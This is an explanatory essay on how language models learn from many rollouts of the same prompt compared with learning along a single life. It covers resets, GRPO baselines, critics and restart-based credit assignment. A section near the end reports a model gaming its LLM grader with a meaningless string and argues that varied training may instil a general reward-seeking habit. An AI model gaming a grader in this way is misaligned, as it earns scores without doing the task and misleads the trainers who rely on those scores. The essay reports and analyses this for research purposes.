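# Learning from many rollouts of identical states compared with learning along one developmental life

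## Rollouts, resets and single lives

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a numerical reward. Trainers usually let the program start over. A chess program plays many games from the same opening position, and a language model writes many answers to the same question before its trainers adjust it. Animals also learn by trial and error, but they meet each situation only once. A child who falls off a step can't return to the moment before the fall, and carries on with both the injury and what the fall taught them. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, write that machine tasks usually come as a series of independent trials, whereas animals live through a continuous stream of experience "in which no state is independent of past states". Learning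 from such a stream, without starting over, is called single-life learning.

A machine can be restarted from the same state and learn from several continuations, while an animal experiences only one. Whether their abilities therefore differ in kind depends on what a restart gives the learner. A simple maze is enough to introduce the terms.

### The terms, in a maze

The maze has a start box and a junction. The left corridor leads to a flap with a piece of cheese behind it, worth 1 point. The right corridor leads to an unobstructed crumb worth half a point. Just after the learner leaves the junction, whichever way it has turned, a random-number generator decides whether the flap will open, with a 60% chance that it does.

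A *state* is everything about a situation that affects what happens next. At the junction, the state includes the learner's position and the food in the maze, but not the setting of the flap, because the generator has not made its draw yet. The learner may observe only part of the state. A still picture of a video game does not show which way the ball is moving, so *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a paper on the Atari games that researchers use as a test bed, treats the screen image as an observation and the console's memory as the real state. For a language model, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) defines the state as the prompt plus all the text so far.

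A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that a learner uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A *rollout* is one attempt at running a policy from a starting state to the end. For example, the learner leaves the start box, turns left at the junction, reaches a closed flap and scores no points. The term is also used in backgammon, where the Rollout function of the program GNU Backgammon plays out one position many times to judge how good it is. A *reset* returns the environment to an earlier state or a fixed starting state so that another rollout can begin there. Rollouts that share a state and then diverge are called *branches*.

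The *value* of a state is the average total reward that a policy receives from that state onward. At the junction, a policy that always turns left has a value of 0.6, and a policy that tosses a coin has a value of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. Each rollout yields a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1, so the learner has to estimate these averages from the rewards of individual rollouts.

### What a restart puts back

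"Starting over" can refer to four things that can be reset separately. The first is the world, which includes the maze, its food and the learner's place in it. The second is the learner's working memory, which is whatever it holds from the current attempt, such as the text in front of a language model or a rat's memory of having just gone left. The third is the parameters, the numbers in a network that training changes for good. The nearest equivalent in an animal is the lasting change that learning makes in its brain. The fourth is the random draws, here the generator's output that controls the flap.

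Resets help a learner only because they restore the environment without erasing what the learner has stored in its parameters. If each reset of a maze also returned the parameters to their old values, a thousand attempts would teach the learner no more than one.

| Learner | World | Working memory | Parameters | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model sampling several answers | Restored exactly: the same prompt | Restored: no answer draws on the others | The same for every answer, changed afterwards | Fresh for each answer |
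| Game agent loading a saved state | Restored exactly | Restored only if saved or cleared with the game | Not restored: the learning stays | Restored if the saved memory holds the generator |
| Laboratory animal between trials | Restored roughly | Not restored | Not restored | Not restored |
| Child | Not restored | Not restored | Not restored | Not restored |

The language model needs fresh random draws for each answer, since otherwise all its answers would be the same. In Atari 2600 games, by contrast, the random numbers can repeat. Hausknecht and Stone's *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* explains that programmers had to fix the seed of the random-number generator in the cartridge. To vary the game anyway, they drew a number on every frame, including the title screen, so that a human player's delay before starting changed which numbers the game used. A program that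 loads a saved state and sends the same joystick inputs has no such delay, so it gets the same game again.

A reset can restore only part of the state. Farrahi and Mahmood point out that ending an episode and resetting a robot's body are separate events that simulators combine. In their experiments, a reset moves the simulated robot's body back but leaves everything else, including the goal it is reaching for, where it was.

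The language model's row holds for a model that only writes text. A coding agent that works through a list of tasks in one workspace is closer to the animal, because it finds its own earlier edits there. *Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates such an agent's reusable text and parameters from its "operational state", which comprises the workspace, the generated history and the tool sessions. An agent that switches to configuration *b* after using *a* may face different code from an agent that used *b* throughout. In the paper's controlled experiments, the inherited history lowered the agent's losses in some set-ups and raised them in others. An agent can therefore benefit from a world that nobody resets, since its past actions may have left that world in better shape.

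### Three levels of access

Learners also differ in which states they can restart from. In the strictest case, which includes animals, a learner cannot restart at all, even from a fixed starting state. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as "one unbroken chain of experience" and calls it the most challenging setting, in which the learner must also cope with its own "youthful mistakes".

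At the next level, a learner may return to any state it has already visited. This is usually called *local simulator access*. In the maze, the trainer can put the learner back at the junction any number of times without making it walk from the start box. Go-Explore, a program that did well on hard Atari games, depends on this access. A language model is easy to reset, since the trainer only has to feed the prompt and part of an answer back in.

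At the most permissive level, a learner can name any state and action, and a simulator returns a reward and a next state. Theorists like this arrangement, called a generative model, but *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2023) explains that it is often unavailable because the learner may not know which states exist. It would have to know, for example, which positions and velocities of a robot arm are physically possible, or which images could be frames of a game. A state the learner has visited is certainly possible, and most simulators can store it.

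Ordinary training falls between the first two levels, because every attempt begins at the start and the learner cannot choose another starting point. Researchers use "online" in different ways. Kakade's online learner never restarts, while the online learner of Yin and colleagues returns to an initial state whenever an episode ends. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) studies another intermediate arrangement, in which learners may begin from a distribution of starting points spread across the state space, as if someone dropped the rat at random places in the maze.

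All of this concerns access to the simulator during training. In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) require the finished policy to run without the simulator, though they note that the Go-playing program AlphaGo also uses its simulator during play. A policy that runs without the simulator learns from several branches of the same state, but cannot return to an earlier state once it is in use.

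### One outcome per case

Suppose a rat gets a single run, turns left and finds the flap shut. It learns that turning left brought no reward this time, but it can't learn from that run what turning right would have brought, however closely it attends.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave this limit its standard name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. A unit *u*, which may be a person, a plot of land or here a single run, has two potential responses, one for each of two possible treatments. The causal effect on that unit is the difference between them, Y(*u*, left) − Y(*u*, right). Only one response ever occurs, so nobody can observe the difference. In Holland's example, a fourth grader spends a year in either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one, and we can see only the test score that follows the programme she took.

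Holland contrasts a light switch with a fourth grader who takes a new course. Most people would say they know what the switch does because they can flick it on and off, but Holland shows that this rests on two assumptions. *Temporal stability* means that the response does not depend on when the treatment is given. *Causal transience* means that the first treatment and the measurement after it do not change the later response. The light bulb plausibly meets both conditions. The fourth grader does not meet the second, because after the new course she can no longer take the standard one as someone who never took the new one, and the same is true of any learner to the extent that it learns.

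A reset guarantees both conditions, provided that the parameters stay fixed during the comparison. One reason to sample a whole group of answers from a language model before updating it is that the same model then writes every answer.

Holland's other solution, the statistical one, is to assign units at random to one of two treatments and compare the average outcomes. This gives the average effect over the population but not the effect for any one unit. In the maze, the average reward over many runs is 0.6 for turning left and 0.5 for turning right, so the average effect of turning left instead of right is 0.1. But no single run has that effect, because it is 0.5 when the flap opens and −0.5 when it stays shut. Holland warns that when effects vary this much, the average may be irrelevant to a particular unit.

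### Fresh draws and repeated draws

In a simulator, the rat's run can be returned to the junction and continued with a right turn instead. If the random number generator draws new numbers, the rerun is a new case, and many such reruns show what each turn does on average. If the generator repeats its earlier numbers, the rerun shows what would have happened in the original run had the rat turned right.

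In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) place questions about actions and counterfactual questions on separate levels of a hierarchy that they name after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A driver who wonders whether braking hard will avoid an accident is asking about an action. A driver who wonders afterwards whether braking prevented the accident is asking a counterfactual question, about something that has already happened. Physical experiments run into Holland's problem with counterfactual questions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) notes that even with generous experimental powers, nobody can run one mechanism twice on the same unit with conflicting inputs. A simulator that stores its random draws can repeat a run on the same unit with a different input.

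Without the stored draws, a learner has to infer them. In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) split an environment into fixed mechanisms and random "scenarios", the parts that the learner's actions cannot influence. Their example is Alice, who took one of two job offers and regrets it. She infers from her experience what the companies must have been like, holds that fixed, and asks how the other job would have gone. Their learning algorithm applies the same steps to logged episodes. They also prove that if the model is right, averaging the counterfactual answers over the observed cases gives the average effect, as in the maze, where 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. The individual effects cannot be recovered from that average, because many patterns of gains and losses also average 0.1.

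Several groups have tried the same with language models. A model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score. One way to sample is to add a separate random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each score and pick the token with the highest total. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) reuses those random numbers after a change to find what the model would have written on that occasion. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the method to student writing, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers the random numbers that could have produced an existing text.

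However, the answers depend on the method used to turn random numbers into tokens. Two methods can agree on every probability and still disagree about what would have happened in a given case. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the Gumbel method always raises the probability of the observed token, which biases its answers towards the text that actually appeared. Counterfactual questions are harder to answer when the agent's internals can't be inspected. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), an analyst watches an agent go through one open gate and asks what it would have done if the other had been open. With access to the internals, the analyst could reset the episode and find out. Without it, the analyst can only answer by drawing on prior knowledge of a population of similar agents. A parent who wonders how a child would have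 turned out at another school can't reset either, and has to rely on knowledge of similar children.

Training on many rollouts from the same state usually uses fresh random draws for each one, so the rollouts share a starting state and little else. Pooling them gives the learner evidence about average outcomes, which is much more than a single life offers at any one moment. It does not show how a particular attempt would have gone if the learner had acted differently.

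### Three meanings of "different in kind"

The claim that competence learned from many rollouts of identical states differs in kind from competence learned along one life can mean three things, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

The contrast between resets and a single life may be a claim about learnability: with resets, a learner can acquire things that one stream of experience cannot teach, at least in a reasonable time. Mhammedi and colleagues show that returning to visited states makes a notoriously hard class of problems tractable. In these problems, a small hidden state is obscured by distractions that the learner's actions do not affect. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) proves that resets can save computation, the first such proof as far as its authors know. However, Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that finding the best policy in a given class can stay intractable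 even for a learner that can return to any visited state. It is also easy to read too much into the positive results, because they compare returning to visited states with ordinary episodic training, which already restarts at the beginning, whereas an animal can do neither.

The claim may instead be about behaviour. Perhaps both learners can master the maze, but their policies act differently, say when a corridor is blocked or after a mistake. Experiments can test this by putting both learners in the same situations, including unfamiliar ones. However, any difference is hard to attribute to resets, because learners with resets usually also get far more practice.

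The claim may also be about history. A philosopher might hold that how a learner acquired an ability is part of what makes it a competence, so that only one of two policies might count as a competence even if they acted alike in every situation anyone could devise. A perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery because of where it came from, whereas a key opens the lock whoever cut it. If competence depends on origin, as a banknote's authenticity does, no test of behaviour could settle whether a policy is a competence. Otherwise, history matters only through the behaviour it produces.

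## Many attempts at the same prompt

The heaviest everyday use of resets is in training language models. The starting state is a prompt, such as a math problem, and the model's several answers are branches from that state. A program checks each answer, for instance by comparing its final line with the known solution, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. What the model learns from repeated attempts depends on how these rewards change its parameters.

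### From a reward to an update

Write π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and R(*y*) for the reward. The trainer wants to raise the average reward, which is the sum of π(*y* | *x*) × R(*y*) over all possible answers. Nobody can list all the answers, and the checker gives no hint of how a slightly different answer would have scored. The *policy gradient* gets round both problems. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. Since ∇π equals π × ∇log π, the gradient of the whole sum is itself an average over answers:

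∇(average reward) = average of R(*y*) × ∇log π(*y* | *x*)

A trainer can estimate an average by sampling. The model writes an answer, the checker scores it, and the trainer adjusts the parameters in proportion to the score to make that answer more likely. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each token's contribution to the update is multiplied by the same score. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this type, consists of only these steps.

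REINFORCE's updates are noisy. Suppose a policy in the maze is equally likely to turn left or right at the junction. A right turn always earns the half-point crumb, so REINFORCE makes right turns more likely whenever it samples one, even though left turns earn more on average. Sampling a left turn produces a larger increase when the flap opens and none when it stays shut. Over thousands of runs the updates favour left turns, but over a handful they can easily favour right turns.

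Subtracting a *baseline* from each reward reduces the noise. Here the trainer subtracts 0.55, the junction's value under the coin-tossing policy. The result is called the *advantage*. A right turn has an advantage of −0.05, while a left turn has an advantage of either +0.45 or −0.55, which averages +0.05.

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, provided that the baseline does not depend on the answer being scored. The probabilities of all answers add up to one, so raising some lowers others, and the average of ∇log π is zero. It remains zero when multiplied by the baseline. But the subtraction can greatly reduce the noise. If the gradients for right and wrong answers are about equally large, the noise grows with the average of (R − *b*)², where *b* is the baseline. For a prompt that the model gets right 90% of the time, that average is 0.9 without a baseline and 0.09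 with a baseline of 0.9. Under the same assumption, the best baseline is the prompt's value, which Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, call optimal. The trainer has to estimate this value.

### The group as a baseline

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, estimates the value by asking the same question several times. The model writes a group of answers with its parameters fixed. The trainer takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

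advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. Training makes every token in the two correct answers more likely and every token in the six wrong ones less likely. A further rule limits the update by ignoring any change that would move a token's probability too far from its value when the model wrote the answer. The trainer then discards the answers and samples new ones from the updated model.

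| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Sum of the positive advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Including an answer's own reward in the group mean does little harm, although it seems to break the rule about baselines. Subtracting the full mean gives exactly 7/8 of what the trainer would get by subtracting the mean of the other seven answers, so before the division every advantage shrinks by the same factor.

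When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is therefore zero. At a success rate of 10%, 43% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. In Xu and Ding's GRPO run, the share of answers in all-right or all-wrong groups rose from about 60% to over 80% during training. One remedy is to keep sampling until the group contains both a success and a failure. Xu and Ding calculate that this takes 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1 answers on average, where *p* is the success rate. That is three answers at 50%, about ten at 10% and a hundred at 1%.

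The signal is strongest when half the answers are right, as Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*. Their method uses part of the answer budget to test each prompt, and skips the prompt for now if the model gets fewer than 12.5% or more than 75% of those answers right. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026) generate a few answers to every prompt, then more where the results are mixed. They reached the same mathematics scores with up to 2.3 times fewer answers. This matters because generating answers took at least half of the training time in their measurements.

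Group sizes varied widely in 2026. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers to each of 64 prompts at a time. Kim and colleagues used groups of 16, 64 and 128. With groups of 128, GRPO needed about 16 million answers to bring a small model (1.5 billion parameters) to its best average score.

### Repeating a state or generalising from others

The trainer estimates a prompt's value by sampling a group of answers to it and taking their mean reward. With a success rate of 25%, eight answers give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.15. A *critic* estimates the same value with a second network, often as large as the language model, which predicts the reward from the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. The critic learns from outcomes across many prompts, so it can generalise to states it has seen only once or never. If the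 group serves only to supply a baseline, a learner with a good enough predictor should not need the group.

Xu and Ding tested part of this with Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), which takes one answer per prompt and has no critic network. For each prompt, SPO keeps two running counts, roughly of successes and failures, and uses the share of successes as the baseline. Suppose the counts are 2 and 6, so the baseline is 0.25. If the model's answer is right, its advantage is 0.75. (SPO later rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts.) SPO then shrinks the old counts, because they came from earlier versions of the model, and adds the new result. If it shrinks them by a tenth before adding the success, the counts become 2.8 and 5.4, and the baseline at the next visit is 0.34. The more the model has changed since it last answered the prompt, the more SPO shrinks the counts.

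With Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, SPO beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 points over five mathematics benchmarks, 63.8 to 60.4. For those scores, the model answered each problem 32 times and its most common answer was graded. The average accuracy of a single answer hardly differed, at 56.0 for SPO and 55.7 for GRPO, and GRPO was ahead on two of the five benchmarks. The result therefore supports the modest claim that training without a group of attempts at each prompt did not lower the model's average accuracy.

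SPO also resets to the same prompts. Before training, the model answers every prompt eight times to set the counts. During training it returns to these prompts, most often to those it gets right about half the time. SPO therefore still compares branches of one state, but the branches are hours or weeks of training apart. Holland's temporal stability no longer holds, because the model changes between visits, and shrinking the counts roughly corrects for this.

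Critics go further, but the usual ones perform poorly on long answers. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the critic in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its limit on step size. The critic correctly judged whether a stretch of an answer had made success more or less likely 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, which is no better than chance. When the model wrongly concluded in one answer that an equation had a single solution, its chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

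Li and colleagues found the same fault and traced part of it to the way critics learn. The only reward comes at the end, so the critic's target at every token is the final 1 or 0. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

average of (prediction − R)² = (mean prediction − R)² + variance of the predictions within the answer

If the critic predicts 0.2 early and 0.8 late in an answer that turns out right, its mean squared error is 0.34. Predicting 0.5 throughout would give an error of only 0.25. Training every prediction on the final outcome therefore pushes predictions within an answer towards a flat line, even where the true value jumps. Li and colleagues instead trained the critic at about three well-separated points per answer. Qwen3-4B-Base then averaged 45.6 on mathematics, compared with 37.6 with an ordinary critic and 39.3 with GRPO. The gains were smaller for the eight-billion-parameter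 version, which averaged 50.5, compared with 48.5 with an ordinary critic and 47.9 with GRPO. Placing the three points at random removed the benefit.

Wang and colleagues changed the form of the prediction. Each new token multiplies the odds of success by a factor, namely how much likelier that token is in answers that end up right than in answers that end up wrong. If the odds are 1 to 3 and the model writes a token that is three times as likely in successful answers, the odds become even. Their critic adds up the logarithms of such factors instead of making a fresh guess at each token. They also trained with only one answer per prompt, which makes their results a fairly direct test of what the group contributes:

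| Training of Qwen3-8B-Base | Source of the baseline | Answers per prompt | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.1 |
| GRPO | Group mean | 8 | 38.5 |
| PPO | Ordinary critic | 8 | 37.5 |
| PPO | Ordinary critic | 1 | 37.4 |
| TPPO | Cumulative critic | 8 | 45.9 |
| TPPO | Cumulative critic | 1 | 44.9 |

Reducing the number of answers per prompt from eight to one lowered performance by one point with the better critic and by almost nothing with the ordinary one. This is stronger evidence than SPO's because a critic does not need to have seen the prompt before. The group of answers therefore mostly provides an estimate that a learner can get in another way.

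There are two reasons for caution about this result. When Wang and colleagues compared critics on a fixed model, the new one scored 52.7% against 50.7% at predicting the direction of local changes. That is still barely better than chance, so it's not obvious why the policy improved so much. Also, ordinary PPO brought the same base model to 37.5 in their experiments but to 48.5 in those of Li and colleagues, on nearly the same benchmarks, so a difference in training set-up can evidently outweigh a difference in algorithm. The researchers also needed resets to measure how good their critics were. Wang and colleagues restarted answers from the middle and sampled about 5.9 million continuations.

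### Why more answers stop helping

If groups estimate a value, larger groups should estimate it better, but with diminishing returns. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so going from eight answers to 128 reduces it only fourfold, from 0.15 to 0.04. Kim and colleagues' results show that larger groups can improve scores very little. GRPO's best average for an eight-billion-parameter model was 47.1% with groups of 16 and 47.3% with groups of 64. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, increasing the group size from 16 to 128 raised the best score from 41.3% to 44.0%, but required eight times as many answers.

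*SALT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason, which is that the answers' gradients partly cancel. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so any part of the gradient that all the answers share vanishes, and the model learns only from the differences between answers. Two answers can look quite different and still push the parameters in nearly the same direction. When Chang and colleagues increased the group from 2 answers to 256, the number of effectively independent directions levelled off. Adjusting the advantages so that the answers' pushes cancelled less raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 60.7% to 64.7%, without any additional answers.

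A learner gains much less from its hundredth attempt at a problem than from its second. Having very few attempts is therefore a smaller disadvantage than it might seem from the number of attempts alone, provided the learner has some other way to judge how well it should have done.

### Karpathy's objection

The best-known complaint about this kind of training comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described a model that tries a math problem a hundred times, gets three answers right, and is then trained to make every token in those three attempts more likely. This reinforces any wrong turns the model took on the way to a correct answer. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute of work yields only one number as feedback.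 He said a human "would never do hundreds of rollouts" and, after finding a solution, would review it to work out which parts had gone well.

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, and far less when success is rare. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the reward carries about a hundredth of a bit on average. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that in ordinary pre-training the model predicts existing text and gets a correction at every token, whereas one reward may have to cover an answer hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Patel argues in *bits per sample* that an attempt approaches the information density of pre-training only late in training, when the model is already fairly good.

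Karpathy objects both to how many attempts the model makes and to how crudely it learns from each. Making many simultaneous attempts at a prompt seems unnecessary, since a model with a good critic did nearly as well with one answer per prompt. But that model still needed thousands of prompts, far more than the handful of exercises from which a student learns a method.

The objection that this learning is crude overlooks the negative advantages given to wrong answers, which can cancel the credit a useless detour gets from correct ones. In the group of eight, suppose the detour appears in one of the two correct answers and three of the six wrong ones. It gets one advantage of +1.73 and three of −0.58, which cancel. A step that appears in both correct answers and only two wrong ones gets a net advantage of +2.31. Comparing many attempts can therefore separate useful steps from useless ones without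 anyone reviewing them, though in a group this small, much of the result is luck. Human review needs fewer attempts because it uses knowledge of why a step worked.

Karpathy holds that humans use reinforcement learning mostly for motor skills and hardly at all for solving problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replied that humans do seem to use it on intellectual tasks. His evidence is that he predicts people better when he assumes this, which is suggestive at best. It also doesn't settle whether a person has to act again to learn again, since the brain may go over one attempt many times afterwards.

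Karpathy himself told Patel that the earlier approach of imitating human answers was much worse, and that a model trained on rewards can find solutions no human would have thought of. Two months later, in a review of the year that Willison (2025) quotes, he credited this training with problem-solving strategies that "look like 'reasoning' to humans", such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps. It's hard to see how so little information could build such strategies from nothing. It could more easily select them if pre-training had already made the model capable of them.

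### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether training on rewards does more than select among answers the base model could already give. That year, Yue, Chen and colleagues published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, which measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. The trained models beat their base models when each gave a single answer, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when each gave very many. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Raising that 1% to 90% through training makes the model far more useful, but does not add a problem to those it can solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes models better at finding solutions already within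 their range, and can narrow that range.

The mechanics of GRPO fit this conclusion. A group without a correct answer produces no update, and at a success rate of one in a thousand, 99% of groups of eight have none. Training can therefore only reinforce answers the model has already found by chance. But each update changes what the model is likely to try next. A solution that needs five unusual steps may be out of reach at first but become reachable once training on easier problems has made four of those steps common. Liu and colleagues (*ProRL*, 2025) trained a small model for much longer than was usual and found tasks that it could solve and the base model could not, however often the base model tried.

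Results from 2026 are mixed on whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, GRPO raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 50.7% to 60.7%, while the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts slipped from 78.0% to 77.3%, which looks like a gain in reliability alone. On the 2025 problems, the chance of at least one success also rose, from 64.0% to 71.3%. But each edition has only 30 problems, so that rise amounts to about two problems, and eight attempts are too few to show what a base model could do with hundreds. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) has a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", a conclusion based on training runs on one or a few graphics processors.

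A side result from Wang and colleagues may be more informative. They trained their models only on mathematics, yet GRPO raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, from 34.8% to 90.2%. Mathematics practice can't have taught the model that much science. It probably had most of the knowledge already and learned to work through a question and state its choice properly. Average mathematics scores also roughly doubled, probably in part for the same reason.

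In training runs of ordinary length on small open models, most of the measured improvement seems to be in reliability. *ProRL* suggests that this reflects the length of training as well as the method. Reliability and new ability are also harder to separate than the dispute implies. If a model's accuracy on each step of a fifty-step proof rises from 80% to 99%, the share of proofs it finishes rises from about one in 70,000 to three in five.

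### Learning what the grader rewards

Training reinforces whatever raised the score, whether or not the trainers intended it. Karpathy told Patel about a run in which another language model graded the answers and the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The answers began sensibly but ended in "dhdhdhdh", a string that was not in the grading model's training data and that it happened to mark as correct. Once a few answers contained this string by chance, comparison with the rest of the batch would have strongly favoured it.

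That model had found an exploitable flaw in its grader. A model might also learn to pursue reward more generally, by working out in each new situation what will score highly.

Varied training should favour a habit of trying to work out what the grader will reward. If training covers a hundred kinds of task, nearly all the updates can reinforce that habit, while only about a hundredth of them reinforce a trick that works on a single kind.

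This argument holds even if the learner never returns to the same prompts. An animal that lives with a trainer is never reset, but it also learns what earns a treat.

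## Restarting an attempt from the middle

GRPO compares only whole answers, so it gives every step in an answer the same credit. A trainer who can restart an answer from the middle can find out which step mattered. Suppose a model fails a problem after ten steps of reasoning. The trainer restores the text as it stood after step three and has the model finish it nine times, and eight attempts succeed. The trainer does the same with the text after step four, and only one of nine attempts succeeds. Step four has cut the estimated chance of success from 89% to 11%, which gives it an advantage of about −0.78. Training can then make that step less likely without penalising the three sound steps before it.

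### From vines to text

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) compares two ways of collecting experience for TRPO, the algorithm from which PPO descends. In the *single path* scheme, the agent runs whole attempts, and the trainer judges each action by the rewards that followed it. In the *vine* scheme, the simulator also returns to some states along those attempts, tries several actions in each, and runs a short branch after every action. For the same number of advantage estimates, the vine scheme's are much more accurate. But it needs far more simulation and a system that can return to any state on the path, whereas the single path scheme can run on a physical robot.

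Both schemes trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. Across seven Atari games, the vine scheme scored higher at Breakout (34 points against 11) and Q\*bert (7,733 against 1,974), the single path scheme scored higher at four others, and they tied at Pong. Schulman and colleagues ran each game only once, so these scores don't clearly show which scheme is better.

Few environments allow such restarts, but text generation does. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) keeps PPO's update but replaces its critic with sampling. At each step of an answer, the model writes nine continuations, and their average reward is the estimated value at that point. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. The model trains on the original answer and uses the continuations only to estimate values.

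Restoring the text takes almost no compute, but generating the continuations slows training. Each round of VinePPO training took up to twice as long as a round of PPO for a seven-billion-parameter model, and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy on competition mathematics in about two-thirds of the time for the larger model and a third of the time for the smaller.

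To see why, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the true value of many intermediate states from 256 continuations each. For most of training, the critic identified the best of five possible next steps at close to the chance rate. Its errors also grew towards the end of an answer, where the text was less like its training data. The sampled estimates became more accurate there, because less of the answer remained undecided.

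A critic can replace the group of answers sampled at the prompt with little loss, but judging the steps inside an answer is evidently harder. But VinePPO predates the improved critics of 2026, so the PPO it outperformed was using a critic that predicted poorly.

### Going back to the first mistake

VinePPO samples continuations at every step, although most steps barely change the chance of success. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) instead focuses on one step of a failed answer. The model reasons in a series of separate thoughts. After a failure, the trainer picks one thought, restores the text before it, and has the model write four new endings. The trainer compares these endings with one another, as in GRPO, and updates the model only on the new text. The other four samples in the budget of eight are ordinary answers to the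 same prompt.

The experiments tested two ways of choosing where to restart. Random-Reset Policy Optimization picks a thought at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization shows the model its own failed answer, asks it to identify the first wrong thought, and restarts just before that thought.

Their theorem gives a reason to expect targeted restarts to work better. Call a state *improvable* if some action there beats the policy's average by at least τ, and let *p* be the share of visited states that are improvable. Restarting at random mixes these states with others where there may be nothing to gain, so the average advantage that the trainer has to detect can be as small as τ*p*. Restarting only at improvable states raises that average to at least τ. Since the number of samples needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, targeted restarts can reduce the samples needed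 by a factor of up to 1/*p*².

The gain per round also rises, because the policy can safely change more when the change affects only states that can be improved. In the table, *N* is the same constant for both methods, *H* is the number of steps in an attempt and *R* is the largest reward for a step.

| | Random restarts | Targeted restarts | At *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples needed per round | *N* / (τ²*p*²) | *N* / τ² | 100 times fewer |
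| Guaranteed gain per round | τ²*p*² / (8*HR*) | τ²*p* / (16*HR*) | 5 times more |

Ignoring constants, the gain is 1/*p* times larger, or ten times at *p* = 0.1, but the constants in the theorem halve this factor. The theorem also covers only a single round of training and assumes an oracle that always recognises an improvable state, whereas a model looking for its own mistakes is fallible.

Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten question sets. Targeted restarts gave the best score on seven sets with Qwen2.5-14B and on six with OLMo-3-7B. Random restarts did about as well as GRPO overall, but their results were inconsistent. On materials science, they scored 37.5% with Qwen, compared with 29.4% for GRPO, but only 37.9% with OLMo, compared with 51.3% for GRPO.

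Oddly, the gains appeared on physics questions and not on olympiad problems, the kind Qwen had practised. Its olympiad score was 26.0% before training, 25.0% after GRPO and 25.5% after training with targeted restarts. On physics questions, targeted restarts scored 45.5% against GRPO's 26.9%, but with a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three runs. If the method worked by giving mathematical steps the right credit, the olympiad score should have risen first.

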